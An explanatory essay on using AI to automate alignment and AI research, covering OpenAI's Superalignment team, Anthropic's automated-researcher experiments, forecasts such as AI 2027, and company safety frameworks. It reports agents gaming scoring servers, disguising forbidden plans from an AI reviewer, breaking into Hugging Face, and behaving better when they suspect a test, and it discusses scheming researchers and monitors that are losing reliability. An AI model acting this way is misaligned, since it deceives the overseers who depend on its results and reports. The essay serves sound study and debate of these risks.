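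The objection therefore weakens the idea that one particular model will be decisive. But the change can still be fast, as the jump in AI's share of Anthropic's research work between March and August 2026 showed. Small steps give more chances to correct mistakes only if developers have enough time between steps to study the results.

### Do the hardest problems come later?

The first automated researchers might be about as capable as good human scientists, while their successors could be far more capable. Methods that work on the first may then fail on the later systems, which matter most. In *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* (2025), Greenblatt accepts much of this argument for work on current models and mostly agrees that safety research is worth much less today than it will be later. One exception is that research on current models may stay useful because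 the best model people can trust in the future may be no more capable than today's.

Joshua Clymer's post *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025) suggests that people can get around the problem by aligning only the first successors, which would then align the next ones. In the discussion that followed, Clymer gave the example of an AI system that faithfully imitates a top researcher doing three months of work. It builds a system that can imitate six months of work, which builds one that can imitate twelve, and so on up to decades. Each system has to judge only a small change, so people would mainly have to make sure that the first one wasn't faking its good behavior. Clymer meant the example to show how trust could carry over from one system to the next, and did not expect anyone to use this exact scheme.

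Yudkowsky compared the idea to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140, with the first group ultimately in charge of a government. Clymer replied that each group would create the next one and would not need to control it. Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could train a system to imitate him successfully without it becoming dangerous. Another participant asked what developers should do when they catch a system faking, since training it not to might only teach it to hide the faking better, and they would struggle to tell the difference. Clymer suggested training against one detection method and using a different one to check whether the faking had stopped, though he agreed that this would be tricky.

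Greenblatt treats the later problems as extra work for the first systems. He thinks the research needed to keep each generation trustworthy might be negligible compared with the research needed to make it more capable, or ten times as much. AI systems could gain time by slowing rivals down or by sharing safety methods with them. If they get a good start, he tentatively puts the chance of success above 90%, even with only about a month's lead over competitors. That estimate assumes that the first systems are already trustworthy enough to improve their successors, and Yudkowsky thinks this step will fail.

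## Can AI systems be trusted to do the alignment research?

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a plan for AI to do most of the alignment research. It set up a team called Superalignment under co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, and gave them four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Companies were aligning their models largely by having people rate the models' answers, and people can't reliably rate the work of a system much smarter than they are. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) therefore set the team the goal of building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then run it on vast amounts of compute to align more capable systems.

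The first automated researcher would itself have to be trustworthy, and the team planned to establish that in three steps:

1. Train the system on tasks that people struggle to judge, with other AI systems helping to grade its work, and study how well its good behavior carries over to tasks nobody can grade.
2. Search automatically for bad behavior, and for signs of trouble inside the network.
3. Deliberately train some misaligned models, and confirm that the checks catch them.

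Leike told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he was optimistic partly because he thought judging work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. If he was right, people could supervise an automated researcher without being able to do its work themselves.

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team lasted about ten months. Citing half a dozen anonymous sources, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never got close to that share and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, so it could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth.

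Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining staff of about 25 to other work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company would put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theoretical methods for future ones. The team lost support before it could show whether its main idea worked.

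### Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment

In December 2023 the Superalignment team published experiments in which a weak AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. Leike later joined Anthropic, where he helped run the April 2026 experiment that gave this problem to AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the experiment in detail.

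The weak model, or teacher, had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and the strong model, or student, had four billion. The main task was to pick which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The teacher labels a set of examples, many of them wrongly, and the student has to learn the task without seeing the correct labels. If the student simply copies the teacher, it ends up no better. A good training method gets the student to use its existing capabilities to avoid repeating the teacher's mistakes.

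The score is the "performance gap recovered":

(student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% recovers 0.25 of the gap between the two, and one that reaches 79% recovers 0.95.

Two of the researchers reached 0.23 in a week by tuning four methods from earlier papers. The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days (800 hours in total) for about $18,000. They submitted their predictions to a scoring server. One of their methods, which recovered 0.93, found a signal inside the student that stayed consistent when the two answers swapped places, then favored training examples where this signal agreed with the teacher.

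People had given each agent a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and did much worse, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers did. A fixed workflow also hurt their results.

The score of 0.97 should be discounted somewhat, because the agents could submit predictions without limit to the server that calculated it. Results on other tasks are a better test. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, which is about twice the human baseline for code. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student model worse on code.

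Anthropic also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training systems. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. That method had recovered only 0.78 in the original experiment, so the trial is weak evidence of how the agents' best work would do at full size. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting the larger model's opinion was too crude, but they also found that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the particular models and data they work with.

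The agents cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing their answer to one question and seeing whether the score rose or fell. Others retrained with many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries, but when they patched one weakness, the agents found others.

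People chose the problem and how to score it, and the problem suits automation. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that most alignment problems have no single objective measure of success. Anthropic picked this one partly because solving it might help with the others. If a weak supervisor could reliably train a strong model, people could use the same methods to train agents on work that is much harder to grade.

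### Repairing known failures

In August 2026 Anthropic tested agents on tasks closer to its everyday alignment work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten known faults to train out of small open models, including deception, flattery of users and leaks of private information. Groups of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on one fault at a time for up to 48 hours, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents tried to improve scores on three to five public tests per fault, and a test they never saw checked whether the improvement was real.

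For each of the ten faults, the best method also improved scores on the hidden test, and the methods the researchers tried on models up to 4.7 times larger still worked. The agents also beat proposals from 28 safety researchers with experience of these faults. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, against an average of 20% for the human proposals. However, the people had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. In a fairer test, starting the agents from a human researcher's idea did not improve their scores.

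The repairs may have harmed the models more than the headline result suggests. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 points. The models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet all ten passed the check. Chance could explain any single drop, but probably not a drop in all ten cases.

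In the most relevant test of automated alignment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the alignment of a slightly stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a simulated audit, in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behavior and another grades the result. The released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same audit, which probably inflated its score, and nobody tested whether the improvement lasts through heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks. The result is still much stronger than that of April's trial on Claude Sonnet 4, where the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

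Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most cases involved retraining the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer. They warn that repairs of this kind need a test to measure progress, so they would miss new or rare faults. Some faults may also appear only after days of independent work, which would make each experiment on them slow. Alignment could then keep improving but fall behind capabilities, which are quicker to test.

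### Work that looks right and is wrong

For most alignment research, no test settles whether an answer is right. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the plan to automate this research could therefore fail even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. They consider a chain in which each generation of agents helps to assess the next. At each step, people need a reliable estimate of the chance that the next system is scheming.

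Capability researchers can train a model, score it and adjust, but alignment researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm to see whether it will. They must rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how well it applies to the real system. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning one that has no clear standard of success and on which people make systematic errors of judgement.

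Combining the evidence is just as difficult. Suppose ten studies suggest that the next model is safe, each result is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming, and the two possibilities start out equally likely. If the studies are independent, the odds of safety are 3 to the power of 10, or about 59,000 to 1. But if all ten depend on the same assumption about how models behave, they may provide little more evidence than one study, and the odds are nearer 3 to 1. That leaves about a one-in-four chance of scheming, even though no single study contains a mistake. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions.

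Human researchers make these errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to catch:

- Developers train agents to win human approval, so the mistakes that survive are the ones people don't notice.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. One might name a file "scheming_test", and so reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested.
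- Agents produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.
- The solution for a very capable system might depend on ideas that people can't follow.

Leike's claim that judging is easier than producing therefore holds for some alignment research but may fail for the parts that matter most. Other sciences have recovered from poor judgement because later experiments exposed the errors. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an "aether", but physicists abandoned the idea because of experiments and Einstein's theory. In alignment, researchers could discover an error only after releasing a dangerous system.

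Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over, but checking whether it did requires grading the hard task. Or they could break a hard judgement into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate it while a person decides a single disputed point. Existing versions of this approach assume that the easier judgements can be combined simply, which isn't true when the evidence is correlated. The researchers suggest testing such methods on finished research projects that the agents have never seen and whose answers people already know. They also suggest having one group plant errors in a body of research while another tries to find them.

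### A researcher with a reason to mislead

All of this assumes the agents are honest. If the first system in the chain is scheming, every later assessment relies on its claims. It would have to do capability work well, because a benchmark would expose bad work, but it could easily do safety work slightly badly without anyone being sure it had.

The cheating in Anthropic's experiments is a related but milder problem. The agents were trying to score well on the task at hand, and nothing suggests that they were pursuing a longer plan. But tests for such plans are getting less reliable. Lermen cites Anthropic's measurements of Claude Mythos Preview. In about 1% of transcripts, the model mentioned that it might be in a test, while probes of its internal state found signs of this suspicion in 29%. When researchers suppressed those signs, the model behaved somewhat worse, which suggests that some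 of its good behavior depended on believing it was in a test.

### Keeping pace or speeding up?

Supporters of automated alignment research point to a shortage of researchers. Wen and colleagues write that they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Carlsmith wants AI labor on the safety side because the shortage will matter more as AI labor speeds up capability work. Leike's January 2026 essay, *Alignment is not solved*, describes how early reasoning models cheated on tests and lied, but concludes that alignment increasingly looks solvable. According to Transformer, he also conceded that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode".

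Critics object that the system the plan needs is also the one that causes the danger. Leike recognized this problem before Superalignment existed. In a 2022 post quoted in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, he wrote that by the time a system makes significant contributions to alignment, AI may already be automating machine-learning research in general. OpenAI now gives the possible help with alignment as one of its reasons for building an automated researcher. A company can therefore present work that speeds up AI as safety work, and the promise of future alignment labor makes it easier to justify going ahead today. Within weeks of the 2023 Superalignment announcement, the entrepreneur Liron Shapira argued for a pause in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*.

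A commenter on Carlsmith's essay adds that companies can measure capability by revenue and recover from failed attempts to improve it, but may not be able to recover from a failed attempt at alignment. If capability research is inherently easier to automate, working harder on automating alignment research won't close the gap, and companies would also have to hold back capability work.

AI companies might not choose to use their AI systems for alignment research. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* finds some version of this plan in the published strategies of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and asks whether companies will spend their AI labor on it once AI reaches human level. The best available evidence is discouraging, because OpenAI would not give its 25-person Superalignment team the compute it had publicly promised. Anthropic's two experiments show that a company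 will fund some of this work, but the $18,000 cost is tiny for an AI company.

The critics' argument is strongest against treating future AI labor as a reason to speed up AI development now. It is weaker as an argument against using AI for alignment research at all, because companies are automating capability research anyway, and alignment research would fall further behind if it were not automated too.

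### What OpenAI does not yet know

In its September 6, 2026 account of research acceleration, OpenAI wrote that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Fortune (2026) reported this statement alongside the company's figures on how far automation had gone. OpenAI said it would slow or stop development if it could not make a system safe enough. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release.

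In *An Alien Mind*, a more personal essay published the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) expects the current speed of progress to continue into RSI. He believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI still directs its research towards RSI because he sees no other way to stay at the forefront. He adds that this doesn't make a great acceleration the right choice for the whole field.

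His main technical worry is whether good behavior carries over to new situations. Companies reward models for following written principles, but this depends on training covering the right situations. They also train models on examples that bring out a well-behaved character, but heavy training on difficult goals afterward can teach a model to bend its principles to reach them. During the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored the spirit of other things they had learned.

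OpenAI has mostly checked for such failures by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. The company tries to reward only the results, not the reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. This matters for Anthropic's experiments too, because its monitor caught cheating partly by reading the agents' reasoning.

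Pachocki wants to use automated research on these problems and build a new safety case for each more capable system, moving only as fast as the evidence supports. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. But he also thinks researchers are unlikely to develop a satisfactory theory of how models generalize any time soon without help from more powerful AI. Developers would have to trust that AI's work on the theory without yet having the theory to check it.

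## How did forecasts come to turn on the automated AI researcher?

How long companies have to solve these problems depends on when AI takes over AI research. Since 2024, some of the most widely read forecasts of advanced AI have centered on that job. Forecasters who take this approach predict when AI will be able to do AI research, rather than when it will learn each of the other jobs people do, and they expect it to learn most of those soon afterward.

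### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, made this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He began with trends, which he outlined for a talk at Stanford that September (Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024)). The computing power behind the leading models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were making it about three times as effective each year. Developers were also getting more out of finished models, for example by turning chatbots into agents. In four years, these trends had taken models from roughly the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a smart high-school student (GPT-4). He thought another jump of that size by 2027 could plausibly bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he pictured as AI about as capable as expert researchers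 and engineers.

In the second essay, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he follows the chain further:

1. An AI researcher works entirely on a computer, so AI can take over the job without robots or laboratories.
2. By 2027 the leading companies would have enough chips to run the equivalent of about 100 million such researchers, soon at more than ten times human speed.
3. These researchers would find a decade's worth of better algorithms, a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency, in a year or less.
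4. That would be another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, starting from AI that already matched human experts.

Aschenbrenner considered a tenfold speed-up a cautious estimate because it would come from about a million times more research effort. He thought the main obstacle would be a shortage of chips for experiments, but he expected automated researchers to use chips better. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments could cut the computing power needed for most projects by 3x to 10x. Even Forethought's formula, in which a lack of computing power strictly limits research, allows speed-ups of up to about 30x. Keeping up a tenfold pace would be harder, because a 100,000-fold gain would use up many of the easier ideas.

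He credits his friend James Bradbury with the most compelling counterargument. Tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning, yet they contribute little to progress at the leading companies, so a much larger research workforce may not help much either. The comparison is imperfect because academics lack the companies' code and chips. Automated researchers would have the code but would have to share the chips.

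Aschenbrenner also described a slower path, in which the last tenth of the job is especially hard to automate. On that path, he expected early versions of an automated researcher in 2026 or 2027, a tenfold speed-up by 2028 and superintelligence by the end of the decade.

### The milestones of AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also worked at OpenAI, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed story about how this might happen. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of agents that gradually take over its research. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the story ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and its millions of readers include US Vice President Vance.

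Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) describes four milestones. For each one, it estimates how much faster software research goes with AI than without it, and how long people alone would need to reach the next milestone.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story | Speed-up | Time for people alone to reach the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, as well as the best human coder | March 2027 | 5x | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 years |
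| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human AI researcher | August 2027 | 25x | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 | 250x | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000x | – |

The definitions also require speed and low cost. A company has a superhuman coder when it can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 agents for each human researcher, and each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this would make coding about 100 times faster. They expect overall research to go only five times faster, because people would still choose the experiments and wait for the results.

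They calculate the dates by dividing the time humans would need by a speed-up that rises along the way. A step that would take humans 19 years would take nine months at a 25x speed-up and less than one month at 250x. Their median forecast for that step is four months, with the speed-up rising from 25x to 250x.

The speed-ups rest largely on judgement and on surveys of AI researchers about hypothetical situations, and the forecasts are very uncertain. For the last step, the 80% interval for the time humans would need runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Even if a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30% chance that getting from a coder to a researcher would be a scientific problem, partly because tests can check code but not whether research is valuable.

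### From time horizons to a date

The date for the superhuman coder comes from two other models, in Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025). The simpler one extends METR's trend in time horizons. Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, and estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months.

They disagreed about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work. Lifland chose ten years, although he thought six months would be enough on typical real work if the times were based on the best people. Jurkovic gave a 40% chance, and Lifland 45%, that each doubling of the horizon would take 10% less time than the one before.

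This assumption has a large effect. The dates below count from March 2025 and leave out the models' smaller adjustments, such as the one for AI's help with research along the way.

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Date if each takes 4.5 months | Date if each takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years | 16 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

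If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting from 4.5 months, any number of doublings would take less than 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months in total. The horizon would therefore pass any length, even a million years, by December 2028. The model's main weakness is that the most aggressive forecasts assume doubling times will keep shrinking, an assumption that limited data can't settle. Lifland and Jurkovic support it with METR's finding that horizons had grown faster since 2024, and they suggest that going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. A commenter on Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* disagrees, arguing that a junior programmer who can finish a task of several weeks still can't plan and guide a very large project.

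Their other model starts from the date when agents saturate RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning engineering problems. It then adds the time needed to close each gap between the benchmark and the real job, such as longer tasks and larger codebases. At the 2024 pace of progress, the median estimates add up to about 33 months for Jurkovic, 43 for Lifland and 75 for professional forecasters at the firm FutureSearch. They disagreed most about how long agents would need to learn to work without ready-made feedback such as tests, with Jurkovic allowing 3 months, Lifland 6 and the FutureSearch forecasters 18. Agents have since improved much faster on tasks with checkable results, so FutureSearch was probably right to treat this gap as large.

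Taking everything into account, Lifland gave a median date of 2030 for a superhuman coder, Jurkovic gave 2028 and FutureSearch gave 2033. All three dates are later than March 2027, when the superhuman coder arrives in the story. Co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year for an intelligence explosion, but that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. Alexander suggested reading the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile.

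Lifland has changed the model several times in response to criticism. In May 2025 he moved the time-horizon model's median from 2027 to 2029. In December he and Jurkovic reported a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. In their example, the code would have used a speed-up of 3.06x at the halfway point instead of the correct 1.87x. The bug had made the model's median about nine months too early. They also said that the forecast relied heavily on intuition, which they considered unavoidable with so little evidence.

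By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for the forecast. Nobody knows which horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. They added two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift. For uplift, they estimate how quickly the gain above 1x doubles, so 1.5x, 2x, 3x and 5x are each one doubling apart. This avoids choosing a horizon, but it depends on measurements of uplift, which are also unreliable.

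### Later, then earlier again

At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" was late 2029. A company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the spring of 2026, he moved his median to mid-2028, and Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

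The largest change came in November, after METR estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now all expect one in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They calculate that AI's contribution to Anthropic's progress is five months ahead of the story they wrote in 2025. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modeling might contain errors.

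Others revised their forecasts after the same report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Paul Christiano's prediction that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and his call for a pause until alignment and security are much better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also lists many skeptics. These revisions draw on the same highly uncertain estimate for one company, so they don't independently confirm one another.

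In July 2026, before this last revision, the AI Futures Project published another scenario, *AI 2040*, as a recommendation it calls Plan A. In it, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The decade in between goes into solving alignment and spreading the benefits and power of AI more widely. Even so, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The plan therefore allows AI to keep changing the economy but bans the step the forecast focuses on, AI improving itself without limit.

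One reader objected that the plan assumes that by 2028 political leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of a race to superintelligence, and asked why the US government doesn't simply take over the companies.

### Company targets

In October 2025 Sam Altman set two public deadlines for OpenAI. The company was to have an AI system that could assist with research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and a stronger AI researcher by March 2028 (eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026)). OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had met the first deadline.

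OpenAI's definition of an intern includes some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but it doesn't state how often the system must succeed or how much direction it may need. This standard is much lower than the one AI 2027 sets for its superhuman coder. Even the system OpenAI wants by March 2028 would work under human supervision.

Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but considers it unlikely to come true and asks for a more precise one. Anthropic's Jack Clark has estimated a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

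These dates are hard to compare with outside forecasts because the companies know more about their own systems, can direct people and chips toward a target, and can decide for themselves whether they have met it.

### What researchers told interviewers

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Eighteen of the 25 said it would amplify all other AI risks, which is also why the forecasts concentrate on it. Seventeen worried that AI would change faster than people and institutions could adapt. Six mentioned that the first company or country with such a system might gain a lasting lead.

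Field and colleagues, who published the study in March 2026, found eight of the 25 interviewees through workshops on topics such as AI for coding and self-improving models, and the rest through published papers and recommendations. Their search terms for papers included "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", but they also asked interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them. Seven interviewees worked at leading AI companies and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

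The sample was not random, so the study doesn't show that 80% of AI researchers hold this view. The interview format may also have encouraged the view, because the questions about risk came at the end, after people had already spent much of the conversation on automated AI research. The interviewers defined this broadly, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models", which arguably covers today's coding agents. Some of the 20 interviewees may have had something much more powerful in mind.

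The study gives better evidence about where researchers disagree. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. One former company researcher said that insiders had seen earlier arguments against fast progress proved wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards skepticism, and one said that raising the idea of an intelligence explosion could make a researcher look like a crackpot. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join the companies, and the companies have a reason to impress investors. Interviewees raised technical doubts about explosive growth in sixteen interviews, but only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

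### How the forecasts have held up

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. He found that superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

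| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
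| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | AI 2027: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were higher than most. The forecasts missed by the most in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

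Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who had taken what the leaders expected within six months and allowed six to 18 months for it would have done well. His own forecasts were too slow, partly because he expected the faster trend that began in 2024 to fade, but it continued.

Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median answers in one survey were close for four of five benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low for the fifth, Cybench, which tests hacking skills. Respondents expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The panel that Todd joined expected less than that on FrontierMath a full year later, so the choice of forecasters matters.

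AI 2027 was among the most accurate forecasts. By the AI Futures Project's own scoring, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in the story. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander also credits it with predicting that coding agents would take over quickly in early 2026. On the podcast AXRP, Lifland said a drawback of including very strange events in the story is that critics can pick them out, and any one of them is unlikely to happen exactly as written.

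An earlier version of the scoring put overall progress at 65% of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that this average hid a failure on the most important measure. The 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction, while uplift, which drives everything else in the story, was at only 17% of the predicted level. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue shows that customers find the models useful, but it is only indirect evidence that the models speed up research.

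The dispute over uplift changed in November. In the spring, Greenblatt estimated that AI made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, and the AI Futures Project told Todd that its estimate was similar. Todd calculated that a gain of that size would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. The AI Futures Project now estimates that overall progress at Anthropic is 1.7 times as fast, so it considers reality ahead of the story. Either AI became much more useful to researchers within months, or at least one of the estimates is wrong.

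*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two reasons to doubt the newest forecast. Karthik Tadepalli had earlier largely endorsed METR's findings, but he now thinks Anthropic may have sped up because it had more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the main cause, but experiments use chips too.

He also argues that METR's estimate is evidence only about automating AI research. Progress from there to AI that matches the best experts in nearly every field may depend on other things, such as data from fields outside AI research. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of such an AI by the end of 2027 at 35% to 65%, and their model includes this step as one more milestone of AI research. Tadepalli points out that people who expect advanced AI to take much longer usually dispute this step, and METR's report contains no evidence about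 it. So far there have been no large effects on growth or employment, as Todd and most other forecasters expected.

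## How did company safety frameworks take up automated AI research?

AI companies use their safety frameworks to set out in advance what they will do when AI takes over AI research. METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a capability threshold for automated AI research, and all use the same two kinds of test. In a replacement test, the company judges whether AI could do its researchers' jobs. In a speed-up test, it judges whether AI has greatly sped up progress.

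### Anthropic

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. That version had no separate threshold for AI research. The closest was a threshold for autonomy, which Anthropic tested with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024 the company set a threshold for AI research and kept the two-to-eight-hour tasks as a checkpoint for identifying models that need fuller testing.

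In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold into two levels (Anthropic, 2026). A model would reach the lower level if it could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and efficiency. At the lower level, Anthropic would have to identify the most pressing dangers from a misaligned model and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic practiced this by writing a report on Claude Opus 4, which it considered below the threshold, and had METR review the report (Anthropic, 2025).

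In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the entry-level threshold. But it wrote that confidently ruling out that capability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

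Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, and the new one has no entry-level threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, has a single threshold for automated research, which the company meets by passing either test:

- **Replacement:** Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
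- **Speed-up:** Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause, so that further progress would probably bring even more acceleration.

The threshold formally covers any field where fast progress could upset international security, including energy, robotics and weapons. Anthropic tests only AI research for now, because it is easier to assess and could speed up all the other fields.

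Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard, because algorithms would have to improve more than twice as fast if computing power kept growing at its usual rate. Suppose that computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall. Two normal years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in that year, which is three years of normal algorithmic gains.

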